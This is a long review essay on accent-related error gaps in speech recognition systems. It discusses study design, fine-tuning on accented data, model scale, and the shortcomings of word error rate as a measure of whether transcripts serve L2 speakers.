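In Dahal and Dahal's dataset from Nepal, seven speakers had no degree and 50 did. With a standard deviation of 15 points, the study could reliably detect only gaps of about 17 points or more. Adding thousands more graduates would lower that minimum only to about 16, because the other group would still have just seven people. Some of the seven may also have been students about to graduate. Dahal and Dahal sensibly recommend using the speaker information only for rough exploration.

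Fair-Speech has 335 speakers in the lowest income group and 41 in the highest. By the same formula, the smallest detectable gap between these groups would be about 7 points if σ were 15. For a recogniser with an average WER below 6%, σ is probably much smaller, but a gap of one or two points could still be hard to detect.

### Some collections are harder than others

Holding the speaker's characteristics constant is not enough if the groups come from different collections. Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, tested four recognisers on six collections of English and scored each first language by how distantly it is related to English. WER generally rose with distance in five of the collections, though often only weakly. In the sixth, Fair-Speech, WER generally fell as distance increased.

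To find out why, they asked four people to listen to Fair-Speech recordings and guess whether each speaker was L1 or L2. The listeners were right 58.8% of the time on average, and only two did significantly better than chance. If people can barely hear the difference, accent should cause few recognition errors. The check was small, but its result is consistent with many of the L2 speakers sounding American.

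Cheng and colleagues then analysed all six collections together, with a term that allowed each to be easier or harder overall. For Whisper small, a one-unit increase in distance, which seems to mean the whole range from the closest language to the most distant, came with about 50% more errors. Differences between collections were larger, with an estimated standard deviation of 1.0 on a logarithmic scale. A collection one standard deviation harder than average would therefore have about 2.7 times the errors, though this estimate is rough because it comes from only six collections.

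The accent effect therefore remained after the analysis adjusted for which collection a recording came from, but differences between collections could easily be larger than that effect. Even within a collection, people with more distant first languages might be less fluent or have worse microphones, and the analysis doesn't adjust for either. It also has no term for individual speakers, although one of the six collections, L2-ARCTIC, has nearly 27,000 recordings by just 24 people. The very small p-values therefore overstate how certain the result is.

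Saha, Bao and Patwari (2026), in *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, also warn that the choice of dataset may affect error rates more than the speakers' characteristics do. They tested software that transcribes speech as sounds instead of words, and compared groups only within the same dataset, using each speaker's average error rate. In one American dataset, the software made significantly more errors on the youngest speakers. In a dataset of international accents, a large difference by age was not statistically significant because one age group had only five people.

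The gap by accent was more consistent. In a set of voice commands, speech recognition made significantly more errors for non-native speakers from Latin America and Asia than for native speakers from almost every region of the United States. Error rates hardly differed among the six American regions.

Saha and colleagues counted errors in sounds, not words, and used software to convert written words into the standard pronunciations that served as references. If someone pronounced "bag" more like "back" and the recogniser wrote down exactly that sound, it could count as an error. The gaps shrank but remained under a more lenient measure that accepts some similar sounds. That measure doesn't cover every accent difference, so some of the measured gap may still reflect how people pronounced words rather than mistakes by the recogniser.

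### Thirteen young men in a quiet room

Individuals can differ greatly even when their age, sex and recording conditions are similar. Wormald and Harrington (2026), in *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition*, used conversations with 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester, in England. Nine came from Punjabi families and four from families the researchers call Anglo. All wore neck microphones in a quiet room, and the researchers took about five minutes of speech from each.

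CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper designed to keep hesitations in its transcripts, had an average word error rate of 9.88%. The rates for individual men ranged from 3.06% to 32.39%. Nine of the 13 men had rates between 6% and 8.5%, so a few men accounted for most of the spread. Without the man with the highest rate, the average would have been about 8%.

That man, whom the researchers call Matthew, spoke quickly and without moving his tongue and lips very far, so many of his sounds were incomplete. He also often broke off or repeated words. Another man, Nihal, spoke almost as fast but very clearly, and had the lowest error rate.

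The total number of hesitations predicted errors poorly. Adeep had the most, 111 in five minutes, but an ordinary error rate. Most of his hesitations were "uh" and "um", which CrisperWhisper transcribed correctly 93% of the time across the whole group. It transcribed repeated and broken-off words correctly only 30 to 56% of the time.

On average, the recogniser did better with the Punjabi speakers than with the Anglo speakers. The three men with the highest error rates were all Anglo. The researchers think speaking style explains much of the result for two of them, and they attribute the third man's errors largely to his Bradford accent, including his shortening or dropping of "the". The Anglo group had only four men, so these results don't establish that the recogniser is biased against Anglo speakers, and the Punjabi speakers' good results don't establish that accents are irrelevant.

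Wormald and Harrington made their reference transcripts by correcting CrisperWhisper's output, so they may have missed some errors despite several rounds of checking. They also chose their explanations after seeing which speakers had the most errors. With many features to choose from, researchers can easily find one that fits an unusual speaker. No single feature predicted the error rate across all 13 men.

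### A crossed design

Researchers could separate accent, schooling, location and device by recruiting people in every combination, instead of taking the combinations that are easiest to find. A study of Indian English might look like this:

| Factor | Versions | Who provides the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Accent | Hindi or Tamil as first language | Different people |
| Schooling | Left school early, or has a degree | Different people |
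| Location | Village or city, within each language region | Different people |
| Device | Cheap phone, expensive phone or good microphone | The same person, on all three at once |

Accent, schooling and location make eight groups, such as Tamil-speaking village graduates. With 36 people in each, the study would need 288 speakers. Every comparison would use all 288, with 144 Hindi speakers against 144 Tamil speakers, 144 graduates against 144 people who left school early, and 144 villagers against 144 city residents. If σ is 15 points, this is enough to detect a 5-point effect of any of the three factors. Testing each factor in a separate study would take about 846 people in total.

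Comparing devices takes far fewer people, because each speaker's voice is the same on every phone. The number of speakers needed is 2.80² × (σ_d / δ)², where σ_d is how much the difference between two phones varies from person to person and δ is the average difference to be detected. If σ_d is 5 points, 49 speakers are enough to detect an average difference of 2 points. The researchers could then pass copies of the same recordings through phone codecs, as Basu and colleagues did with Hindi.

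The design could also test whether a cheap phone raises WER more for one accent than for another. The researchers would calculate how much each person's WER rises on the cheap phone, then compare the average rise for Hindi and Tamil speakers. With the same 5-point variation, they would need 98 people per accent to detect a 2-point difference, and they would have 144. Testing whether schooling matters more for Tamil speakers than for Hindi speakers would be much harder. With 288 people, the study could reliably detect such a difference only if it was at least about 10 points.

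The researchers could use spoken questions and picture prompts like Vaani's, and have everyone listen to and repeat a few short recorded sentences, so that all speakers say some of the same words. Transcribers should come from the speakers' own regions, work from the recording made with the best microphone, and not know how much schooling any speaker had.

Some groups would be hard to fill, such as people who left school early but speak enough English to take part. These might include drivers, tour guides and market traders, who may be more confident speakers than others with the same schooling. Researchers can't assign people to leave school or live in a village, so the study would also need to record other ways the groups could differ, such as age, income and years of using English. Graduates might also have milder accents than other people with the same first language. Listeners who don't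 know the speakers' backgrounds could rate the strength of each person's accent, so that the researchers could check whether the schooling gap remains among people with similar accents.

The study could not fill all eight groups with native English speakers, because very few people in Indian villages grow up speaking English. The fairest comparison would be between native English-speaking graduates in cities and the 72 Hindi- and Tamil-speaking graduates in cities, all recorded on the same devices. With 72 native speakers, the smallest gap the study could reliably detect would be about 7 points.

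Equal groups make it easier to separate causes, but they don't match the population. To estimate the gap people experience, the researchers would weight each group's results by its share of English speakers and by the phones its members own. In the invented example, this weighting would return the raw gap of 6.2 points instead of the 2-point gap between people with the same phone.

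## Whether adding accented or regional training data closes the gap

Researchers can test a recogniser on the same speech before and after fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, targeted set of recordings. The speakers, phones, rooms and reference transcripts stay the same, so any change in errors comes from the extra training. If training on accented recordings from a quiet studio removed the whole gap for people using cheap phones, the phones are very unlikely to have been its main cause.

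Accented recordings usually differ from a model's earlier training data in more than accent. Fine-tuning on them also adapts the model to the local mobile phones, the names and subjects that come up, and spelling choices such as "all right" or "alright". Testing native English speakers under the same conditions helps to separate these effects from the effect of accent. Suppose fine-tuning on Tamil-accented speech lowers WER from 20% to 12% for Tamil speakers, and from 10% to 8% for native English speakers using the same app and mobile phones. About two of the eight points probably come from the shared phones, vocabulary and transcription style, leaving about six for accent.

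Haq and colleagues fine-tuned Nemotron, a small NVIDIA recogniser, on financial questions in various British accents with telephone-like sound. On the NatWest test of spoken banking questions, WER fell by 1.6 points for southern English speakers, 2.2 for Scottish speakers and 3.0 for a mixed group that included Welsh, Northern Irish and Yorkshire speakers. All groups could benefit from the banking vocabulary and telephone sound, so the mixed group's extra 1.4 points over southern English speakers are a better estimate of the effect of training on regional accents than the full 3.0. The estimate is rough because each group had only 20 to 26 speakers.

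### More speakers or more accents

Yong, Pratap and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness*, asked what helps when developers have no recordings of an accent at all. They fine-tuned a multilingual Meta model on American volunteers reading audiobooks, then tested it on the six L2 accents in L2-ARCTIC. They report character error rate (CER), which counts wrong characters instead of wrong words. Each of these models learned from five hours of speech:

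| American speakers in training | Minutes from each | CER on L2 accents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 19.8% |
| 5 | 60 | 17.3% |
| 10 | 30 | 15.9% |
| 15 | 20 | 15.7% |

The number of speakers mattered most. Fine-tuning on 15 speakers instead of one removed about a fifth of the errors, even though the fine-tuning data contained no L2 speech. Most of the improvement came with the first ten speakers. More minutes per person also helped when there were several speakers. With only one speaker, increasing the audio to as much as 40 hours lowered errors on American speech but left CER on the L2 accents at around 20%, so the gap grew.

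Adding accents made little difference in one experiment, which used an hour of speech from each of 20 speakers and replaced up to four of the Americans with Irish, British, Canadian and New Zealand speakers. The character error rate (CER) fell slightly at first and then rose again. However, these are all native (L1) accents, which have little in common with the pronunciation of Vietnamese or Korean speakers of English. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether adding non-native (L2) recordings would help.

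Audiobook volunteers also record at home, so 15 speakers can mean as many as 15 different microphones and rooms. Yong and colleagues did not control this variation, and it may explain some of the benefit credited to extra voices.

Varied pronunciation may help even when it doesn't match the target accent. Halychanskyi, Bozdag and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Synthetic Accented Speech for ASR Fine-Tuning*, generated Indian- and Korean-accented English with a synthetic voice adapted to one speaker of each accent. A language model changed some sounds to imitate the accent, such as the "w" in "will" to a "v". As a control, the team changed the same share of sounds at random.

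Fine-tuning on the random version worked almost as well as fine-tuning on the imitated accent for Indian English, and only modestly worse for Korean English. This doesn't rule out the accent explanation, because the synthetic voice had already picked up some of the real speaker's accent, so the random version contained some of it too. Real recordings worked much better than either. Averaged over three Indian speakers, WER was 25.6% before fine-tuning, 16.9% after fine-tuning on the imitated accent and 11.4% after fine-tuning on real speech. With only three real Indian-accented sentences, adding 500 synthetic ones lowered WER from 19.5% to 16.8%, but with about eight or more real sentences, the model did better without the synthetic ones.

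### Twenty-five districts of India

If accents vary from place to place, a recogniser trained on speech from one district should do best there. Basu, K J and colleagues (2026), in *A study on the impact of region specific data on the performance*, tested this for five Indian languages, not English. They used recordings from Vaani, the collection in which people describe pictures. For each of 25 districts they fine-tuned one copy of Whisper small and one of a wav2vec 2.0 model, then tested both on that district and on others with the same language. These are the average WERs for Whisper:

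| Language | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on the same district | Fine-tuned on another district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maithili | 162% | 65% | 75% |
| Chhattisgarhi | 145% | 54% | 61% |
| Kannada | 166% | 90% | 94% |
| Bengali | 307% | 50% | 51% |
| Hindi | 134% | 34% | 39% |

Speech from any district with the right language produced most of the improvement. Matching the district lowered WER by another one to ten points with Whisper and three to six with the wav2vec 2.0 model. Whisper's very high starting WERs make its improvement on pronunciation look larger than it was, because a WER above 100% requires inserted words. Much of the gain from fine-tuning may have come from Whisper no longer adding words that nobody said.

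Accent explains only part of even the smaller advantage of local data. Some of Vaani's pictures showed local subjects, so speakers in one district would tend to mention the same things, and the local transcribers may have shared spelling habits. A model fine-tuned on a district's recordings could learn both the common subjects and the spellings.

Basu and colleagues also found that WER tended to rise with the distance between the training and test districts. The average correlation was 0.21 for Whisper and 0.30 for the wav2vec 2.0 model, so distance was associated with roughly 4% to 9% of the variation in WER. The calculations appear to include the district each model was trained on, at a distance of zero, so the advantage of local data could by itself produce some of the correlation. The study had four to seven districts per language and between half an hour and 12 hours of training speech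 from each, so developers can't use these figures to decide how far apart to collect recordings.

### Calls to two Scottish charities

Torgbi, Clayman and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects*, worked with real telephone and online calls in English. One set came from an advice charity in north-east Scotland and the other from a housing association in the south-east, and most of the callers had Scottish accents. For comparison, the team used a public collection of people from around the British Isles reading sentences into a studio microphone. They fine-tuned one copy of Whisper large-v3 on 47 hours of the north-eastern calls and another on 46 hours of the south-eastern ones:

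| Model | Studio readings | North-eastern calls | South-eastern calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Whisper large-v3 | 3.64% | 33.6% | 22.2% |
| Fine-tuned on the north-east | 3.98% | 24.0% | 20.8% |
| Fine-tuned on the south-east | 3.97% | 30.8% | 17.3% |

The north-eastern calls are spontaneous conversations about debt, benefits and housing, with worse sound than the studio readings, so the 30-point difference between the two is not the effect of a Scottish accent. Fine-tuning lowered the WER by 9.6 points in the north-east and 4.9 in the south-east, but both rates remained far above the studio figure.

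Each model also improved on the other region's calls, by 2.8 points in the north-east and 1.4 in the south-east. In both cases, that is about 29% of the improvement from training on the region's own recordings. Torgbi and colleagues suggest that the two dialects share features. In both sets of calls, people were also asking an organisation for help, often over the telephone, and professional transcribers wrote down what they said. Any of these similarities could explain the transfer.

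The errors show that the models learned several things at once. On the studio readings, the original Whisper wrote "canvas lying" for Cambuslang, a town near Glasgow, and "bald cat" for "bored cat". The north-eastern model got both right. The first correction probably depends on knowledge of British place names, and the second on knowledge of British vowels. On the calls, many of the remaining differences were stylistic, such as "alright" for "all right". A model that adopts the transcribers' style scores better without recognising speech more accurately.

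To isolate the effect of accent, Torgbi and colleagues could fine-tune Whisper on the same amount of speech from English-accented callers to the same charities. If that worked nearly as well, the Scottish accents would explain little of the improvement. The researchers would also need to exclude every adviser in the test calls from the training calls, because a model can learn an individual's voice as well as a region's accent. They separated their training and test data but don't say whether the same advisers appear in both.

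### Accents left out of training

Testing on an accent that was absent from the fine-tuning data shows how much a model gains from accented speech in general. *Pseudo2Real* (Lin, Li Liang and colleagues, 2025) did this with ten African accents of English, divided into two sets of five. Whisper small had an average WER of 54.9% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the other five accents lowered it to 48.6%, while fine-tuning on the tested accents lowered it to 41.0%. Training on other African accents therefore gave about 45% of the improvement gained by training on the tested accents (6.3 of 13.9 percentage points).

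Some of that shared benefit may come from vocabulary, since some of the sentences are medical, such as a warning about "colonic polyps". Training on transcribed speech in the right accents helped a lot, but the WER was still 41%, which is too high for Whisper small to be reliable for these speakers.

Collecting recordings is often easier than transcribing them, so Lin and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on Whisper's own transcripts of the target accents. They compared human and automatic transcripts of the other accents to estimate how such training distorts a model, then corrected for it. The average word error rate (WER) was 45.0% with no human transcripts of the target accents.

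In *Mixture of Phonetic Experts Based Low-Rank Adaptation of Conformer Models* (Dahal, Guragain and colleagues, 2026), leaving an accent out of the training data seemed to make almost no difference to WER. The team left out each of the six L2-ARCTIC accents in turn and fine-tuned a small Conformer on the other five, training only a small set of added weights. Average WER on the missing accent fell from 17.9% to 11.4% with one set of added weights and to 10.0% with separate sets for vowels, nasals and four other kinds of sound. When the training data included all six accents, the WERs were 11.3% and 10.4% respectively.

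If those figures are comparable, the model learned hardly anything specific to one accent. It may have learned habits common to many L2 speakers, or just the sound and style of L2-ARCTIC. But the two tests must differ in some way that Dahal and colleagues don't explain, because the WER before fine-tuning is 17.9% in one and 30.8% in the other, apparently for the same model and collection. They also don't say whether they kept the test sentences out of training when they left out an accent. All L2-ARCTIC speakers read largely the same sentences, so the model might have learned some of them from other speakers.

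### Gains for some speakers and losses for others

Fine-tuning can narrow the gap between L1 and L2 speakers partly by making recognition worse for L1 speakers. In *Mixture of LoRA Experts for Low-Resourced Multi-Accent Automatic Speech Recognition*, Bagat, Illina and Vincent (2025) fine-tuned all of Whisper small's weights on L2-ARCTIC. WER fell from 13.77% to 12.21% on L2 speakers who were not in the training data, but rose from 5.78% to 7.90% on the clean part of LibriSpeech. The gap shrank from 8.0 percentage points to 4.3, and more than half of that change came from the extra errors on LibriSpeech.

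Training a separate add-on for each accent avoided most of this loss. When Bagat and colleagues averaged the six add-ons, the L2 error rate was 11.77% and the LibriSpeech rate was 5.81%. Averaging worked better than using only the add-on that matched the speaker's accent, which again suggests that L2 accents have something in common. The best results came from giving the matching add-on half the weight and splitting the rest among the others.

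Fine-tuning can also make recognition worse for accents missing from the training data. When Bagat and colleagues fine-tuned all of Whisper's weights, it got worse on the accents they had left out, whereas a Conformer that Dahal and colleagues fine-tuned in the same way improved on left-out accents. This may be because Whisper had already learned from far more varied speech than a typical small Conformer, so fine-tuning could erase more of that learning. In the African test, fine-tuning on other accents improved recognition for nine of the ten accents but raised WER for Hausa speakers from 60.6% to 73.8%, an increase that an average across accents would hide.

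*Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (Swain, Maji and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger gains on conversations in 26 accents of English. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered Whisper large's average WER from 58.3% to 26.7% and narrowed the gap between the best and worst accents from 114 points to 30. Since a 114-point gap means at least one accent had a WER above 100%, some of the improvement must come from fewer invented words, as in the Indian districts.

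Swain and colleagues then made three changes to the training, one of which put extra weight on whichever accent had the most errors. The changes lowered the average error rate to 24.1%, but the best and worst accents still differed by 31 points. On SeamlessM4T, a Meta model, the method helped almost every accent, but not Urdu-accented or Indian English. Swain and colleagues suspect that the model's original training included too little of both.

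### Whether larger general models will close the gap anyway

Collecting speech for each accent is slow, and general models keep improving. If these models will soon recognise everyone's speech, a developer in Nepal or Nigeria might do better to wait for them.

In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether the gap had narrowed across 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025, using eight sets of accented English recordings. For each set, they measured the difference in word error rate between a standard American or southern English accent and the accent with the highest average error rate. Averaged over the systems, this gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points across the sets. It shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those it widened again in the latest releases.

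Some newer systems were far worse than older ones. On one set of sentences, WER for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 points higher with Meta's MMS than with the earlier Whisper model. Metzger and colleagues blame how developers test their systems. Only 12 of the 61 benchmark evaluations in developers' own reports considered accent diversity, so a developer could easily miss such a failure.

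This shows that newer systems are not reliably better, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from size. Meta built MMS to cover more than a thousand languages, not to beat Whisper at English, and users can keep an older system if it works better. With 16 systems, a correlation between release date and gap must be about 0.5 or stronger to be statistically significant, so the test could miss a moderate decline in the gap.

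Comparing models from the same family tests the effect of model size better, and the results are mixed. Ginjala and colleagues found that the highest error rate for any accent in Common Voice was 2.7 times the lowest with the smaller Qwen3-ASR model and 1.8 times with the larger one. But Whisper's word error rate for Indian speakers was 17.6% with the small model, 13.2% with medium and 19.0% with large-v3, which often added words that nobody had said.

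General models have had their best results on accented English in direct comparisons with specialised ones. On the Indian psychiatric interviews that Kumar and colleagues collected, Gemini made less than half as many errors in English as Sarvam's system, which was built for India. In the NatWest test, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had an average WER of 11.1% without fine-tuning. Nemotron, which has about a third as many parameters, had an average of 16.1% after fine-tuning on British banking questions. The difference between the best and worst accent groups was 1.6 percentage points for Qwen and 1.5 for Nemotron.

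These results don't show that accented data is unnecessary, because Gemini's undisclosed training speech may include a great deal of Indian English. A general model can do well because it is large or because its training data already includes the right recordings.

The strongest result for targeted data collection is in Indian languages, not English. For *Monsoon* (Banga, Dhir and colleagues, 2026), the company Voice Arena recorded pairs of people talking on their own phones and produced about 3,500 transcribed hours in each of seven languages. The team fine-tuned Whisper medium separately on each language and tested six of the models on IndicVoices, which another group had collected. They scored the models with a version of WER in which a language model ignores differences that don't change what the speaker said. Fine-tuning cut Whisper's error rate from 57–93%, depending on the language,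 to 10–16%. The average of 13.0% beat Gemini 3.1 Pro's 14.9%, but Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2 did better, at 11.8%.

The recordings came from hundreds of phone models in each language, so Whisper's training data covered a range of devices and conversational speech as well as pronunciation. Careful preparation also helped. In three languages, 1,000 hours of Banga and colleagues' finished data led to 10 to 39% fewer errors than 1,000 hours collected in the same way, on the same devices, but with only one round of human transcription and little filtering.

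Adding training audio kept reducing errors, but by less than an earlier finding predicts. Banga and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that Whisper's word error rate in a language halves with every 16-fold increase in training audio. At that rate, going from 1,000 to 3,500 hours should remove about 27% of the errors, but on IndicVoices it removed 11 to 14%.

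## Whether a low average error rate means the system works for the speaker

Speech recognisers now get fewer than 10% of words wrong on much second-language English. Some argue that this is good enough, because a reader can follow a transcript with a few wrong words and someone dictating a message can correct it before sending. Others argue that the remaining errors fall mostly on names, numbers and technical terms, which are hard to predict from context and which a bank or hospital needs to get right.

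WER can't settle this, because it counts every word equally. Suppose someone says "please pay fifteen thousand rupees from my savings account to my landlord for this month's rent", which is 16 words:

| Output | Errors | WER | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| please pay **fifty** thousand rupees from my savings account to my landlord for this month's rent | 1 | 6% | 35,000 rupees too much |
| pay fifteen thousand rupees from savings account to landlord for this month rent | 4 | 25% | Correct |

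"Fifteen" and "fifty" differ mainly in stress and a final "n", so they sound almost the same when a speaker stresses both syllables equally and drops the "n". An app could catch a mix-up by reading the amount back before paying, but people whose numbers it often gets wrong would have to repeat themselves more than others.

An average error rate also doesn't show how often a transcript has no errors. Hollands, Blackburn and Christensen (2022), in *Evaluating the Performance of State-of-the-Art ASR Systems on Non-Native English*, tested two recognisers trained on audiobooks, using recordings from the Speech Accent Archive, where every speaker reads the same passage. WER was 2.6 times as high for L2 speakers as for L1 speakers with one recogniser and 3.9 times as high with the other. But L1 speakers, a quarter of the collection, had 85% of the perfect transcripts, so they were about 17 times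 as likely to get one. Newer recognisers make fewer errors, but when a task needs every word right, the gap between L1 and L2 speakers can still be much larger than the gap in WER.

### Payments and groceries in Svarah

Svarah, the Indian English test, gave each speaker 15 prompts for everyday requests. Whisper large had a WER of 11.2% on these requests, compared with 6.2% on read sentences and 7.4% on unscripted answers. The older Wav2Vec2's WER rose from 22.8% on read sentences to 34.6% on the requests.

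One prompt is a request for a payment from a nine-digit bank account to a payment ID that contains a ten-digit number. If a recogniser got each digit wrong 1% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get all 19 digits right about 83% of the time (0.99¹⁹). About one payment in six would have at least one wrong digit. Real errors tend to occur together, so the true share of payments with an error would probably be lower.

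Javed and colleagues attribute the extra errors to names and numbers, but they don't report how many of the wrong words were names or numbers. Some errors could also arise because the software and the reference transcript write long numbers differently. Google's Indian English version and Microsoft's US version did better on the requests than on read sentences, which doesn't fit the explanation, although both services' results were odd in other ways.

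### Medicine, parliament and names in African English

Ashungafac, Sanni and colleagues (2025), in *AfriSpeech-MultiBench*, tested 19 recognisers on 79 hours of English from 11 African countries, with 108 accents. They work for Intron Health, the company that makes Sahara V2, which had the lowest error rate in most categories. These are some of the WERs:

| Type of speech | NVIDIA Parakeet 0.6B | Whisper large-v3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Sahara V2 |
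|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read sentences, general and clinical | 30.2% | 26.5% | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Conversations, medical and other | 11.2% | 13.5% | 12.5% | 12.0% |
| Simulated medical consultations in Nigeria | 29.4% | 31.8% | 27.3% | 18.1% |
| Parliamentary debates, the "legal" category | 18.5% | 20.0% | 19.4% | 13.0% |
| Names, numbers and voice commands | 41.9% | 43.2% | 37.8% | 11.7% |
| Call centres | 21.0% | 24.7% | 23.4% | 13.5% |
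| Short clips, pauses and silence | 40.9% | 33.8% | 32.0% | 7.9% |

Names had by far the highest error rates. Whisper's WER was 73.1% on clips of African names, 31.6% on commands such as transferring $500 to a bank account, and 18.1% on numbers. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 67.4%, 36.9% and 16.4%. Both models did better on numbers than on ordinary read sentences, so these results support the view that errors are concentrated on important words when those words are names, but not when they are numbers. The name clips average only two and a half seconds, which leaves little context to help the recogniser. Some names also have several accepted spellings, so some of the errors counted for names may be harmless.

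The three general systems in the table made fewer errors on the mixed conversations than on any other type of speech, although Ashungafac and colleagues describe conversation as a major weakness. The simulated consultations were much harder, perhaps because of their medical vocabulary. Whisper's WER was 32.6% on read clinical sentences.

Some of the worst results probably have little to do with accent. IBM's Granite model had a WER of 99.6% on the conversations but 20.7% on the noisy parliamentary debates. The conversations last about eight minutes each and the parliamentary clips about 16 seconds, and the team did not split long recordings. Granite may have transcribed only the start of each conversation, in which case nearly all the words after that would count as missing.

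The last row of the table doesn't test only African accents either, because its short clips include speeches from the European Parliament. But inventing words during silence is a fault in any voice service. The scoring seems to give each silent clip a one-word reference, so Whisper's WER of 41.9% on the silent clips means it produced about 42 invented words per hundred clips, while Sahara V2 produced none.

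### The claim of five to ten times as many errors

Ashungafac and colleagues conclude that error rates on African speech can be five to ten times those on standard tests, but elsewhere in the same paper they put the difference at roughly two to five times. The ratio depends on which recordings are compared:

| African English, compared with | Whisper large-v3 | Parakeet 0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Read sentences, with LibriSpeech | 13.2 times | 17.9 times |
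| Parliamentary debates, with European Parliament speeches | 2.1 times | 3.1 times |
| Conversations, with a standard collection of meetings | 0.8 times | 1.0 times |
| Average of the first six types of speech, with the average of seven standard tests | 3.4 times | 3.9 times |

The error rate was five or more times as high only in comparisons with the easiest standard tests, such as LibriSpeech. It was two to three times as high in the fairer comparison between parliamentary recordings. Conversations showed no clear rise, although those recordings could easily differ in sound quality and in how many people talk at once. The paper gives no standard-test scores for commercial services such as Gemini, so readers can't check the claim for those services.

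Results also varied by country. Whisper's WER was 27.2% in Ghana and 26.5% in Nigeria, but 16.7% in Kenya and 16.2% in Uganda. Accent may explain some of the difference, but the recordings from each country also differ in their mix of debates, names and read sentences.

Sahara V2's figures by country are unreliable. Its WERs for Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, Uganda and South Africa are the same five numbers, in the same order, as its WERs for conversations, parliamentary debates, consultations, names and call centres. Someone almost certainly copied them from one table into the other. Sahara V2's lead in the comparison by type of speech is large enough to take seriously, but it would be more convincing if people outside the company repeated the test.

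### When a score for numbers counts every word

*AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026), a later study from the same company, repeats the claim of a fivefold to tenfold rise for African accents, citing earlier work. Its own results can't test that claim because they cover 20 languages used in Africa, including Swahili, Hausa, Zulu and French, but not English.

They tested five models: Sahara-v2, Gemini 3 Flash and three sizes of the open-source Omnilingual ASR. Gemini 3 sorted the transcripts into ten subjects: agriculture, culture, education, finance, general, government, health, sport, telecoms and transport. The researchers also calculated WER separately for sentences containing numbers or names:

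| Sentences | Sahara-v2 | Omnilingual 7B | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 16.1% | 28.5% | 32.8% |
| Health | 16.1% | 28.5% | 29.9% |
| Government | 18.7% | 26.0% | 30.9% |
| Telecoms | 25.4% | 31.0% | 35.1% |
| Containing a number | 20.3% | 27.2% | 31.1% |
| Containing a name | 23.1% | 27.9% | 31.7% |

For Omnilingual and Gemini, sentences with names or numbers were no harder than general ones. But these scores count every word in the sentence, so a recogniser that gets only the name wrong in each ten-word sentence has a WER of 10%, even though it gets every name wrong. Awobade and colleagues would need to score the names and numbers alone to find out whether errors fall on the important words.

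The differences between subjects may also be unreliable, because people who checked a sample of Gemini's subject labels found that only 42% were right. Noisy, unscripted speech was not always harder to recognize than the mainly read speech in an earlier version of the test. Between the earlier version and the newer one, the average word error rate rose from 20.6% to 23.8% for Sahara-v2 and from 27.2% to 32.2% for the largest Omnilingual model, but fell from 36.8% to 32.1% for Gemini.

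The way the researchers removed bad recordings may have favoured Sahara. They listened to clips on which their best-performing model had unusually high error rates and discarded those with bad audio or the wrong transcript. If that model was Sahara, as its results suggest, this would have removed more of the faulty clips that raised Sahara's error rate than of those that raised the other models' error rates.

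### One street name at a time

For *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*, Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026) asked 78 people in the United States to say "I'm on" followed by each of 29 San Francisco street names. They scored 15 models from OpenAI, Deepgram, Google and Microsoft only on the street names, the part of each recording that mattered. The models got 44% of the names wrong on average, although *How speech models fail*, a summary by Together AI, which employs some of the researchers, gives 39%. Whisper large had a word error rate of only 14% but got 27% of the street names wrong, because "I'm on" is easy to transcribe and makes up much of each recording.

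The models transcribed 64% of names correctly for people whose only primary language was English and 46% for people whose primary languages did not include English. The second group had just ten people, so the 18-point gap is a rough estimate. Another 49 people listed both English and another primary language.

Rare vocabulary explains only some of the errors. When the researchers gave a list of all 29 names to the models that accept written instructions, average accuracy was still only 76%. A taxi company could add such a list, but its drivers would still go to the wrong street fairly often unless the system asked passengers to confirm the street.

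Training on the names helped more. Zhou and colleagues used voice-cloning software to insert the street names into sentences in 16 other languages, which varied the names' pronunciation. Training on fewer than 1,000 of these clips more than doubled Whisper base's accuracy for people whose primary language was not English. Synthetic speech in one language gave no special advantage to speakers of that language. Training on different street names hardly changed overall accuracy, so most of the benefit probably came from learning the names themselves.

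### Scoring by meaning

A recogniser that leaves out an L2 speaker's hesitations can have a high WER even though a reader would understand the speaker perfectly. Hollands and colleagues therefore call for measures that give more weight to communication. Torgbi and colleagues found that differences in spacing, self-corrections and time formats also counted as errors. Scoring by meaning would ignore most of these differences and give the payment command with four missing or shortened words a perfect score.

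The command with the wrong amount also means nearly the same thing, because both outputs are requests to the bank to pay this month's rent from a savings account. A program that measures overall similarity could easily give them almost equal scores. A language model acting as judge might detect the wrong amount, but only if its instructions make clear that every number matters.

Even for names, how much a difference matters depends on the task. Writing "Laxmi" instead of "Lakshmi" is harmless in a message to a friend, but it could stop a clinic from finding the right patient's record. Zhou and colleagues accepted "Caesar Chavez" for "Cesar Chavez" because both lead to the same street, but they did not accept "Bont" for "Font".

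For a voice service, a better score would combine the two methods. Researchers would list the details the task needs, such as the amount, account and recipient, and require all of them to be right. They could score the rest by meaning. The result would be the share of requests the service could carry out correctly, which researchers could compare between L1 and L2 speakers.

### Measured effects in job interviews

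The most direct evidence on whether recognition errors affect decisions comes from hiring. One of the main results is from *Automated speech recognition bias in personnel selection* (Hickman, Langer and colleagues, 2024), which used two sets of mock video interviews, with 1,014 and 414 people. The researchers transcribed each interview by hand and with four recognisers, then trained software to score the interviews from each kind of transcript. The comparisons included L2 English speakers, and in nearly all of them the commercial recognisers were less accurate for some groups. But this caused no meaningful bias in the interview scores.

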